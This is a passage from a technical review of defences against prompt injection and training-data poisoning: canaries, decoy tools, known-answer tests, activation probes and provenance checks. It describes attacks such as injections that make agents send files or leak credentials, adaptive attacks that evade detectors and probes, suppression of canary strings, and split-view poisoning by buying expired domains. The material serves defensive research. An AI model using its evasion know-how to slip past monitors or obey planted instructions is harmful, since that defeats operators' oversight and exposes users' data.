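from the bottom among n harmless answers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 999 harmless answers and a target of 1%, it is the 990th lowest score. A new harmless answer then has at most a 1% chance of scoring higher, provided it comes from the same mix of tasks as the calibration set. In a small test with a 1% target, 99.8% of harmless answers stayed within the threshold, compared with 98.4% for a threshold set by hand.

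Calibration controls false alarms but doesn't make an attacker take the bait. If the context holds m real credentials and k fakes, and the attacker takes one at random, the chance of detection is

P(detect) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

where β is the chance that the detector misses a fake that has leaked. The measured β was 1%, so ten fakes beside one real credential would give a 90% chance of detection. That chance falls to zero if something in the context shows which credential is real, for example a label connecting it to a working tool.

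Scanning answers for canaries caught 30% of attacks in a mixture of public collections, with no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts. A filter that screened the input caught 60% of the attacks but flagged 15% of the harmless prompts. Together they caught 82%, 22 percentage points more than the filter alone, with the same 15% false-positive rate. The canaries caught only 6% of 50 artificial conversations in which an attacker extracted a credential a little at a time.

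The scanner read only the model's written answers. Chauhan and Revankar describe this as a severe blind spot, because agents mostly pass credentials in the arguments of tool calls. They recommend scanning those arguments too, before each call is sent. Their system also includes an activation probe.

### Documents with a hidden mark

Some decoy documents contact their owner over the internet when a person opens them. That signal is lost when a thief pastes the text into an AI service, because only the words are copied. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding an identifier in the text itself and having the AI service check for it before its model reads the document.

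The identifier is a 128-bit code calculated from the file's name or number and a secret key. It can be hidden in an existing document by replacing some characters with look-alikes or inserting invisible ones. Alternatively, a small language model can write a decoy document whose word choices encode the identifier, and compatible character marks can then be added.

Both versions survived ordinary copying and standard text clean-up in every test. The version that combined word choice with character marks also survived 97% of attempts to strip hidden characters, but combining incompatible layers reduced that figure to zero. Paraphrasing the document with a language model defeats every version.

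These marks let an organisation identify its documents after they leave its network. In a simulated attack, ransomware sent stolen files to an outside language model for analysis, and a check for the marks blocked the files before the ransomware encrypted anything. The method needs the AI provider's cooperation, and a thief can avoid it by running a model locally.

Raz and colleagues calculate that a random code would match one of ten million registered identifiers with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³², and they report no false positives. But a match shows only that the document is marked, so an employee who uploads a marked report for a summary sets off the same alarm as a thief. Detectors that look for invisible characters as a sign of prompt injection could also flag these documents.

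### Decoy tools and perfect precision

Munirathinam proposes adding tools with no legitimate use to an agent's tool list, and argues that a call to one confirms an indirect injection with 100% precision. The support for this claim is the design itself and 20 unit tests, which test whether the alarm code runs correctly, not how agents behave.

In *AgentShield*, Rassul and Rashid (2026) tested decoy tools on agents. They added three decoys to the simulated workplaces in AgentDojo, with names that openly suggest data theft or administrative control. Their system also checks the arguments of tool calls against lists of approved values, such as known bank accounts. They ran 512 attacks on each of four models.

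| Model | Alarms from decoy tools | Alarms from approved lists |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 120 |
| GPT-5-mini | 59 | 127 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 106 |

In the paper's main result, AgentShield caught 91% of successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and all of them on GPT-5-mini. This is weak evidence for decoys, because the decoys raised only 82 alarms in 2,048 runs, while the approved lists, which are an ordinary access control, raised 458. The GPT-5-mini figure is also hard to interpret, because the paper reports 125 successful attacks on that model in one experiment and none in another of the same size.

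Decoys produce few alarms because most attacks can succeed without touching them. An injection that tells an agent to email a file needs only the email tool. Rassul and Rashid acknowledge that this attack gets past every layer of their system if the recipient is already on the approved list.

The precision claim has problems too. Models choose tools by their names and descriptions, and can choose wrongly. Munirathinam's default decoys have names that suggest administrative and debugging consoles, and an agent asked to fix a server fault might reasonably try one. The openly criminal names in AgentShield make this mistake less likely, but may make the decoys easier for an attacker to recognise and avoid. Munirathinam's detector also raises an alarm when a text merely mentions a decoy's name, so the tool's own documentation could trigger it.

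Rassul and Rashid recorded no false alarms in 485 harmless runs, all on GPT-4o-mini. They calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 0.79%. But the runs were 97 tasks repeated five times, and counting each task only once raises that limit to about 4%.

Even rare false alarms matter when a decoy catches few attacks. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains an attack, and the agent calls a decoy in 11.5% of attacks, as GPT-5-mini did. If the agent also calls a decoy in one of every 1,000 harmless runs, only about one alarm in ten is real, compared with about nine in ten if it does so in one of every 100,000. A decoy can therefore have very high precision, but an operator has to measure that precision on their own agent and tasks.

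Attackers may also learn to spot decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an attacking agent identified decoy servers 97% of the time when its prompt listed clues, and 19% of the time without them. Decoy tools might be easier or harder to recognise. Rassul and Rashid wrote 48 attacks assuming the attacker knew something about their defence, and agents still called the decoys 87 times in about 1,700 runs. However, some of those attacks asked for a decoy by name, which a real attacker would have no reason to do.

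Watching tool calls avoids one weakness of text classifiers, their dependence on language. On the same researchers' prompts, Protect AI's detector flagged 2.1% of harmless texts in English but 97.5% in Kurdish, and Prompt Guard 2 caught about 1% of attacks in every language tested. AgentShield's detection rate varied between languages by 2 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model.

Alarms from decoys can also provide labelled examples for training other detectors. Rassul and Rashid trained a classifier on patterns of tool use in runs that had set off a trap, and it reached an F1 of 0.990 on models that were not in its training data. The test covered only attacks that set off a trap, so the classifier's performance on other attacks is unknown.

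### Test tasks and second runs

Known-answer detection uses a model's tendency to follow planted instructions to detect them. The detector asks a separate model to repeat a random key and ignore the text that follows, which is the web page or email being checked. The model should repeat the key if the text is harmless, but if it follows an instruction in the text instead, the key will be missing from its output and the detector will flag the text.

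An ordinary model sometimes resists the injection and repeats the key, so the attack goes undetected. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains the test model to be easier to hijack. Training alternates between two steps. The first revises injections so that the test model still repeats the key but the application's own model obeys the attacker. The second retrains the test model so that it fails to repeat the key when given those injections but still repeats it when given clean text.

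In tests covering seven tasks and nine published attacks, DataSentinel had a false-positive rate close to zero and missed at most 7% of injections. Known-answer detection without the special training had a false-positive rate of up to 10% and missed up to 21% of attacks written by an optimisation program. Liu and colleagues also found DataSentinel effective against three adaptive attacks, except when the attacker wanted the same kind of task done with a wrong result. For example, an attacker who wants a spam filter to pass spam doesn't need to give the model a new task.

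Nasr and colleagues later bypassed DataSentinel in every case they tested. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) attributes the weakness to the design of known-answer detection itself and concludes that fine-tuning or adversarial training cannot easily fix it.

The method can also miss attacks that were not designed to evade it. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) tested DataSentinel on requests for hidden instructions, and DataSentinel detected 38.3% of them. Such a request often contains no instruction to override another task, so the test model may well repeat the key.

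MELON, a 2025 defence by Zhu and colleagues, detects injected instructions by running the agent twice. It records the agent's tool calls in the normal run, then repeats the run with the user's request replaced by a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. A summary shouldn't require sending an email, so if the agent sends the same email in both runs, the instruction probably came from the tool output.

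This comparison looks at what the agent does, so it can detect an injection even when the wording looks ordinary. Rassul and Rashid report that it has a false-positive rate of 9.28% and doubles the computation required. At that rate, if one run in 1,000 contained an attack, only about one alarm in 94 would be real, even if the method caught every attack. Nasr and colleagues' automated attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with that information. Participants in their competition produced another 69 successful injections.

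### Canaries in retrieval collections

A canary might also protect a document collection, but the published tests concern theft rather than poisoning. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes CanaryRAG, which detects users who try to copy a private collection by making the model repeat its passages. The system adds random strings to the retrieved passages as the application assembles the prompt, so the stored collection stays unchanged. If one of the strings appears in the answer, the system stops the output.

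A user who suspects that canary strings are in use can try to keep them out of the answer. CanaryRAG therefore runs the model a second time on the same request, with an added instruction to output the strings. If too few appear, something in the request is probably suppressing them. The table shows recall with and without this second run.

| Attack | Answer check only | With second run |
|---|---|---|
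| Ordinary extraction | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Request tries to suppress the strings | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| Request asks for disguised output | 23.4% | 95.6% |

The false-positive rate was between 0.08% and 0.15% on three collections. At the higher rate, if one request in 1,000 were an ordinary extraction attempt, about 40% of alarms would be real, a far larger share than for most of the text classifiers described earlier. The second run raised total computation to 1.9 times that of an unprotected system. Xie and colleagues wrote the evasive requests themselves and did not run a search that revised them after each failure, so recall may be lower against an attacker who keeps revising.

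Researchers have put watermarked documents into a collection so that its owner can trace it after a leak. No one seems to have published a test of whether canaries planted in a collection can detect poisoning. This would probably be difficult, because a canary reveals that someone has read or copied it, and a poisoner can add a document without doing either. An operator could regularly ask a question with a known answer and watch for a change, but poisoning usually targets particular questions, so this would work only if the attacker picked that one.

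### How early the alarm comes

An operator can run a test task on a page before the main model reads it, and discard the page if it looks suspicious. The other devices measure exposure or use, so they usually raise an alarm only after the model has followed at least part of the injection.

Detection can still come early enough if the software checks each output before releasing it. CanaryRAG checks each block of text together with the next one before releasing it, so the user doesn't see the canary string. A program that scans tool arguments can stop an email containing a fake password before it leaves. A decoy tool does nothing when called, and the application can end the run at that point. None of these checks reverses earlier actions, and an agent may have forwarded a real document before it called the decoy tool.

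A fake password raises an alarm only when someone outside steals it and tries to log in with it. By then, the real passwords stored beside it have probably leaked too. The operator can still replace the real passwords and work out which session exposed them, particularly if each session had its own fake.

Canaries therefore suit actions that an operator can briefly delay or undo, such as sending a message or stealing a key. They offer little protection against a false answer that a user reads and believes, because that attack doesn't have to move anything the defender planted. A lack of alarms is also weak evidence of safety. The credential scan missed 70% of attacks, and the decoy tools raised no alarm in about 96% of attacked runs, although many of those attacks had failed anyway.

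## Reading the model's internal activations

An activation probe can raise an alarm after the model has read an injection but before it has written anything, whereas most canaries raise one only after the model has started to follow the injection. The probe examines the numbers the model computes while reading. These may differ when the text contains an instruction, even if the wording gives a text filter little to match.

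### How a linear probe works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation or hidden state, which the next layer updates. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, has 28 layers, and each produces 3,584 numbers per token. Most probes use the last token's activation, because it can include information from all the earlier tokens and the model uses it to choose the next token.

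Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, built probes for agents that use tools. They read the activation h at the point where the agent's turn begins, just after the latest tool output. The probe then calculates

z = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. The function 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns z into a probability, and the probe raises an alarm if the probability exceeds a threshold. If h had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights 1.5 and 0.5 and b = −1, then z would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability would be 0.82. That would set off an alarm at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

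To find the weights, Dong and colleagues recorded agents working on AgentDojo tasks. They labelled each moment by whether the latest tool output contained an injection, even if the agent didn't obey it. Training adjusts only w and b, not the model. They trained a separate probe for every layer because the most useful layer differs between models. It was layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B and layer 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2.

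The probes worked on eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They achieved an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979 on tasks, attacks and system prompts that were all absent from training. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used scores from the same test to choose which layer to report.

A probe adds little computation because the model already computes h. For an h of 3,584 numbers, the probe adds 3,584 multiplications, while a 7-billion-parameter model performs roughly 7 billion to process a single token.

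### Why activations might reveal an injection

Developers train chat models to recognise and follow instructions, so a model probably has to represent internally that a passage contains one. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found layers that separated clean text from injected text in several instruction-tuned models, but no layer separated them well in a version of Llama 3.1 8B without that tuning. Dong and colleagues did find a strong signal in the untuned versions of two Qwen models (AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945), so instruction tuning may not always be necessary for the signal to appear.

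Activations may also help detect attacks that ask for disguised output. Chauhan and Revankar trained a probe to detect attempts to extract real credentials. It reached an AUROC of 0.998 with a false-positive rate of 1.5%, while searching the model's answers for the credential reached an AUROC of 0.73. The probe still helped detect attempts when the attacker requested the credential in an encoding absent from its training data. They describe this as a controlled laboratory result, partly because they knew where the credentials were in the prompt.

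A signal in the activations doesn't mean the model will act on it. The browsing agents in BrowseSafe++ often followed injections that the same models could recognise, and Dong and colleagues found a similar gap. To narrow it, their system inserted a short passage about resisting injections at the start of the agent's reasoning when the probe raised an alarm. On difficult AgentDojo settings, the attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to 0% for Qwen3.5-27B.

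### TaskTracker and PIShield

TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi and colleagues published in 2025, compares a model's activations before and after it reads outside text. If a user asks for a summary of an email, reading the email shouldn't change the task. TaskTracker checks the difference, h_after − h_before, for signs that the task has changed. Zou and colleagues point out that this may fail when the injection stays close to the original task, for example by asking for a wrong answer to the user's own question.

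PIShield checks whether the outside text contains an instruction, regardless of the user's task. It gives a model only this text, reads the last token's activation at one layer and applies a linear probe. Zou and colleagues trained the probe on 20,000 examples, half clean passages and half passages with an added instruction. They chose the layer at which the probe most accurately classified a held-out fifth of these examples.

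They then compared PIShield with other detectors on six clean collections, two of them made up of long documents, and eight attack collections. The table averages false-positive rates separately for short and long texts.

| Detector | FPR, short texts | FPR, long texts | Average miss rate | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | under 1% | 1% | 1.4% | 0.033 |
| TaskTracker | 2% | 79% | 31.7% | 0.519 |
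| DataSentinel | under 1% | 100% | 10.4% | 0.753 |
| Prompt Guard | 44% | 34% | 8.7% | 0.012 |
| PIGuard | 1% | 0% | 70.2% | 0.013 |
| Protect AI | 7% | 18% | 75.9% | 0.012 |

TaskTracker missed 3% of the attacks in the collection published with it but 62% of those in another public collection, CyberSecEval2. A competitor made these measurements, and TaskTracker might do better with settings chosen by its developers.

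PIShield's low false-positive rate depends on clean text containing few instructions. Real emails often contain them, such as a request to bring a laptop to a meeting, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that PIShield may flag legitimate instructions. A poisoned document that only makes a false statement also contains no instruction for PIShield to detect.

### RevPRAG and BASIS

For poisoned retrieval collections, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, therefore look for signs that the model is about to give the attacker's answer. RevPRAG reads the last input token's activations at every layer and passes them to a small neural network, because a linear probe on one layer would miss patterns that span several. The network learns to place activations of the same kind close together. It trains on sets of three activations: an example a, another example p of the same kind, and an example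 n of the other kind. Training minimises

L = max(distance(a, p) − distance(a, n) + margin, 0)

The loss is zero when the distance from a to n exceeds the distance from a to p by at least the margin. To classify a new answer, RevPRAG finds the closest of 100 labelled examples and gives the answer that example's label, "correct" or "poisoned".

Tan and colleagues tested five models on three question-answering datasets. Recall was between 97.0% and 99.9%, and the false-positive rate was between 0.1% and 7.0%. The number of planted passages made little difference. With only one planted passage on HotpotQA, recall was at least 97.0% on the three models tested. Filters that look for agreement between passages need several. For Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA, recall was 97.3% and the false-positive rate was 1.7%. At those rates, if one question in 1,000 drew a poisoned answer, about one alarm in 18 would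 be real.

It is unclear what RevPRAG learned to detect, because every "correct" example combined accurate passages with a right answer, and every "poisoned" one combined planted passages with the attacker's answer. The network might respond to the false claim, or to a by-product of the attack, such as the copied question that misled other retrieval filters. The models tested, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3 8B, are also old.

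Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, read attention weights instead of hidden states, as Microsoft's backdoor scanner does in part. Each attention head in a model divides its attention among the earlier tokens. For every head, BASIS calculates

ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data + ε)

where S_ins is the last token's attention to the developer's instructions, S_data is its attention to the outside text, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A value near 1 means that the head attends mostly to the developer.

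BASIS applies two linear probes to these ratios. An existence probe estimates whether the text contains an injection, and a breach probe estimates whether the model will follow it. The system blocks an input only if both scores are high.

In tests on six models and four tasks, the existence probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on every model. The breach probe averaged 0.953 on the harder task of separating successful from failed attacks. On a sentiment-classification task with the weakest set of developer instructions, Qwen3-8B resisted 322 of 500 attacks. The existence probe alone would have blocked all 322, even though the model could still have done the user's task. With both probes, BASIS blocked 12.4% of those 322, while 1.6% of all 500 attacks went unblocked and succeeded.

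The clean inputs in these tests contained no planted text, so the perfect AUROC doesn't show whether the existence probe can tell an injection from a harmless instruction.

### A near-perfect score that gibberish could match

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, June 2026) is a cautionary example. Li, Fan and Zhuang trained a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read screenshots, using recorded web-browsing tasks. They added a banner containing an injection to some of the screenshots, and the probe distinguished these from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998.

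They then changed the banner's content but kept its position, font and colour. All the results in the table come from the original probe, without retraining.

| Banner content | AUROC against clean screenshots | AUROC of injection against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| No text, coloured rectangle | 0.691 | 0.990 |

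The probe did not distinguish injections from gibberish. It did rank injections above harmless instructions more often than chance, so it may have responded to some of the meaning, but the researchers used only five harmless texts. The test also covered only one model and 20 browsing sessions.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues hid injections in the page's text or in tool outputs. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.771, while a classifier given four numbers about each step reached 1.000. One of those numbers was the difference in length between the prompt and its clean copy, which is zero for every clean prompt and positive for every attack. A real operator has no clean copy to compare, so this classifier would be useless in practice, but it shows that a classifier can pass a test of this design without reading the text.

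Dong and colleagues replied in August that such shortcuts matter less with more training data. As they enlarged the training set, the gap narrowed between the probe's AUROC on training data and its AUROC in unfamiliar settings. However, that comparison can't reveal a shortcut that exists in both.

### Position and length in agent tests

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, October 2026) looked for such a shortcut by applying Dong and colleagues' method to six open models, with about 23,000 AgentDojo runs per model. The method takes its attack examples from moments just after an agent reads an injection and its harmless examples from other moments in the same runs, so the two groups also differ in how far the conversation has got and how much text the agent has just read.

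Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on seven numbers about position and length, with no access to the text or the model. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.98 in applications it had seen in training and 0.91–0.96 in new ones. The probes scored 0.97–1.00, so most of their apparent success could have come from the same cues.

The researchers then compared each attack with harmless cases at the same moment of the same task. A "clean twin" is that moment without the injection. A "look-alike" keeps the injection's formatting but contains a harmless notice, and a "harmless instruction" is an ordinary request addressed to a human reader. They trained a new probe whose harmless examples included clean twins, look-alikes and other moments from clean runs. They also added attacks in plain text so that the probe could not identify attacks by formatting alone. The table gives the median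 share of each type that the probes flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

| Test case | Standard probe, familiar applications | New probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | New probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-text attack | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |

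The new probe also uses a slightly different classifier. When both probes used this classifier, changing only the training data cut false alarms on clean twins in familiar applications from 41–80% to 4–27%, depending on the model. Training on clean twins removed most of the effect of position, and training on look-alikes removed most of the effect of formatting.

In new applications, the probe kept its low false-alarm rate but missed 42% of plain-text attacks. How well it separated attacks from clean twins also varied by model. With each probe's threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins, the new probe caught 96% of attacks on Qwen3-8B, compared with 78% for the standard one. On Qwen3.5-9B, it caught only 31%, compared with 23% for the standard probe. It did slightly worse than the standard probe on the two Nemotron models.

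### Thresholds and the cost of a second check

Operators often use a probe to choose which tool outputs go to a slower check, such as a language-model judge. A false alarm then takes time to check but doesn't block anything. Kale and Vishwanath calculated the checking time for a million tool outputs, 1% of which contained attacks. In familiar applications at a threshold of 0.5, the standard probe would send a median of 315,000 outputs to the slower check and the new probe 74,000. At one second per check, that is 88 hours for the standard probe and 21 for the new one.

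A stricter threshold removes most of this difference. When the researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of normal outputs from the training applications, both probes sent about 20,000 familiar outputs to the second check. The new probe caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard probe. Most of that gain came from the new classifier, which caught 91% even with the standard training data.

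At least 11,000 of the new probe's alarms would be false, because only 10,000 of the million outputs contain attacks.

Which probe works best on a new application depends on how the operator sets the threshold. With the threshold carried over from the training applications, the new probe caught 82% of successful attacks and the standard one caught 80%. With a threshold that flagged 1% of the new application's normal outputs, the new probe caught 74% and the standard one caught 87%. That threshold is higher than most clean twins' scores, so it hides much of the standard probe's weakness.

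Kale and Vishwanath also trained a word-frequency classifier on the same examples, using only the text of the latest tool output. In familiar applications, it caught all the successful attacks on the median model and flagged just 4% of look-alikes. But at a threshold of 0.5, it flagged only 85% of plain-text attacks, compared with 96% for the probe. AgentDojo reuses attacker accounts within each application, which may have helped both classifiers. When the threshold was carried over to new applications, the word-frequency classifier caught only 38% of successful attacks, compared with 82% for the probe. The clearest benefit of reading activations in this test may be that the threshold still works in new applications.

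### Google's probes for cyber misuse

Probes are already in commercial use. Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products, according to Kale and Vishwanath, who cite the company. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives more detail about a different application, detecting users who ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. These probes have difficulty with long inputs, and injection probes could have the same problem.

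A basic version scores every token and averages the results:

score = (1/n) × Σ w·hⱼ

where n is the number of tokens and hⱼ is the activation of token j. If ten tokens score 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 1 in a 100-token prompt but 0.0001 in a million-token prompt. A harmful request inside a large body of code can therefore disappear. An attention probe uses a weighted average, with weights that depend on the activations, but this didn't solve the problem when the researchers trained it only on short prompts.

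They redesigned the probe to take the highest score instead. Their chosen version calculates a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and uses the largest, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute it. The table compares versions on long prompts and on attacks that another language model disguised as stories.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
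|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Training on long prompts worked about as well as the redesign but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Using the highest score can cause false alarms on long inputs, as it does for text detectors that scan a document in windows. One version that took the highest single-token score for each of 20 learned patterns flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

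Kramár and colleagues also paired the chosen probe with a prompted Gemini model. The system uses the probe's decision when the probe's score is very low or very high and sends the other prompts to Gemini. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone. They also report that the pair can have a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving. The work informed probes that Google later deployed in Gemini, but the researchers note that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

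### Adaptive attacks on probes

Zou and colleagues are more optimistic about PIShield. They gave an automated attacker full access to the model and the probe, and had it search for injections that would both evade detection and make the model obey. PIShield missed at most 2% of these injections on four datasets. They suggest that the two goals may be inherently contradictory, since text that the model treats more strongly as an instruction should also be easier for the probe to recognise. But other research has found that attackers who know about a probe can sometimes make an effective attack look harmless to it.

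Dong and colleagues' probes also held up against rewritten injections, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992 on two models. But their search kept the injections that fooled the agent and did not try to lower the probe's score, so they did not test whether an attacker could do both. Kale and Vishwanath did not test adaptive attacks.

### Access and retraining

A probe needs the model's activations, which a provider can read but a customer of a hosted model usually can't. BASIS also needs the attention weights and a record of which tokens came from the developer. A customer could instead run a small open model over the same text. Dong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on other agents' conversations, and a probe on its activations performed about as well as a probe on each agent's own. This approach requires an extra pass through the small model instead of reusing activations the agent has already computed.

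The weights in w fit one layer of one model. After a model update, the same position in h may represent something else, so the operator has to retrain the probe and reset its threshold. Fitting the weights is quick. For Qwen3-8B, 256 examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.909 in unfamiliar settings. Collecting realistic examples takes longer. Kale and Vishwanath used about 170 GPU-hours to run their six agents and extract the activations. An operator would also need harmless cases that resemble the attacks in its own application.

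## Provenance of documents and data

Text filters and activation probes both respond to what a document contains, which an attacker can keep rewriting. Provenance is where the document came from. An attacker can reword an email as often as they like, but they can't make it come from the victim's manager without getting into the manager's account. Munirathinam argues that the defences that hold up against adaptive attacks tend to use properties like this, which an attacker can't easily change. The system has to establish the source when the document enters, without relying on a sender's name in the text, and store it where the document's author can't edit it.

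### Web pages that change after listing

Many public training sets for image models are lists of web addresses with captions. The maintainer publishes the list and each developer downloads the images, because distributing copies would cost too much or raise privacy and copyright problems. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, exploited the delay between listing and download. When a domain name expires, whoever buys it decides what later visitors receive. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different content at the same address.

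For each of the ten datasets studied, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images for $60 a year or less. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total.

The researchers tested whether such small shares matter by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and training a model on the altered copy. The model gave a chosen image the attacker's label 60% of the time. They also bought six expired domains from each dataset, logged visits, and found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

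A domain name identifies content weakly because it can change hands. A cryptographic hash identifies the content itself. The maintainer publishes a hash for each file, and the developer discards any download that doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues recommend the hash function SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, so the check should catch every swapped image.

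A cryptographic hash check also rejects harmless changes, such as a website resizing its pictures. Carlini and colleagues had the original files for a dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a developer who used the check would keep a third of the dataset. If the changes to the other 1.8 million were all harmless, the check had a false-positive rate of 62%. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

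After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes. Three large datasets published after the paper first appeared lacked them. Developers also have to check the hashes. Two older face datasets had them, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them.

### Edits just before a snapshot

Developers can use a hash to check that a file has not changed since the maintainer recorded it, but not to detect poisoned text that was already there. Wikipedia publishes copies of all its articles twice a month, and many developers train models on these snapshots. The copying follows a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before it is copied. Volunteers may soon remove the edit from the live site, but it stays in the snapshot, and every developer who downloads that snapshot gets the poisoned text in a file with the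 correct hash.

Carlini and colleagues used past edits to estimate that an attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. They made no edits themselves. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. Editing limits and account bans would lower these figures in practice.

When a reputable site publishes text from unknown authors, review can catch malicious edits that hashes cannot. Carlini and colleagues suggest delaying each snapshot's release and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimate that editors would remove 90% of vandalism with a one-day review period, compared with 50% with five minutes. Subtle edits that look correct to a person would still get through.

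### Official guidance on training data

*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends keeping a signed record of a dataset's history. The supplier signs the original data, and anyone who changes it signs the new version. The database stores each version as a new entry without overwriting old ones. Before a training run, the developer checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developer stops the run and audits the data. If someone later discovers a poisoned file, the record helps identify who added it.

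For datasets that are lists of web addresses, the guidance adopts the remedy proposed by Carlini and colleagues, in which the publisher supplies hashes and the data is checked against them at download. A general web crawl has no trusted original to hash, so the guidance suggests accepting an item only if it appears on many different sites, because an attacker would then have to poison many of them. That rule would be hard to apply to ordinary text, much of which appears only once. The guidance says organisations that can't vet crawled data should avoid it until there is some way to establish trust.

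The guidance also asks foundation model developers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. Such a certificate covers only compromised data that someone has already found, and a few hundred undetected poisoned documents may be enough to create a simple backdoor.

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the advice, but this does not show that they follow it. The trade publication ExecutiveGov, previewing a defence conference in February 2027, lists the guidance among government measures against data poisoning but gives no figures on its use. The six datasets that added hashes did so before the guidance existed, at the request of Carlini and colleagues.

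### Source trust in retrieval collections

The operator of a retrieval collection has more control than someone who trains on a web crawl, because documents usually arrive through an account, a shared folder or a known feed. Kumar and Sahaym describe a design in which the system attaches a source identifier to each document on entry and ignores anything the document states about its own origin. A filter can then set a different threshold for each source. In their rule, the system blocks a passage if its estimated probability of being poisoned exceeds

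τ = 1 / (1 + ρκ)

where ρ is the harm from admitting a poisoned passage divided by the harm from blocking a genuine one, and κ is an adjustment for the source. Suppose that ρ is 9. For a neutral source, with κ at 1, the threshold is 10%. A κ of 4 for a distrusted source lowers it to 2.7%, and a κ of 0.25 for a trusted one raises it to 31%. A passage with a 20% estimated probability of being poisoned would get through only from the trusted source.

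Trust in a source can be based on past reviews of its documents. A simple estimate of the source's poisoning rate is (b + 1) / (n + 2), where n is the number of its documents reviewers have checked and b is the number they found to be poisoned. If reviewers checked 98 documents from a source and found none poisoned, the estimate is 1%. For a source with no history, it is 50%.

Source-aware ranking uses trust earlier, when the retriever chooses passages. For example, a retriever might multiply each passage's similarity to the question by its source's trust score. A planted passage with a similarity of 0.95, from an account with a trust score of 0.4, would score 0.38. It would rank below a genuine policy page with a similarity of 0.80 and a trust score of 0.9, which would score 0.72. An attacker can raise the similarity by copying the question into the passage, but that doesn't change the trust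 score. However, correct information from a new source also ranks low.

Testing such a system is harder than building it. Suppose a benchmark takes its clean passages from Wikipedia and labels every poisoned passage "source X". A rule that blocks source X then has 100% recall and no false positives without examining the text. The score reflects how the researchers assigned the labels and would be the same for a completely different attack. Kumar and Sahaym report a "provenance leakage" of 1.000 in their own tests and therefore don't present source trust as a detection result. A more informative benchmark would mix poison into sources that also supply many genuine documents and include honest sources with no history.

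Attackers can also manipulate the trust scores. An attacker might publish good documents for months before planting a bad one, or open many accounts. Kumar and Sahaym assume that the identity system prevents attackers from using many accounts. They also consider an attacker who tries to lower the trust scores the filter gives honest sources, which would remove genuine documents from answers.

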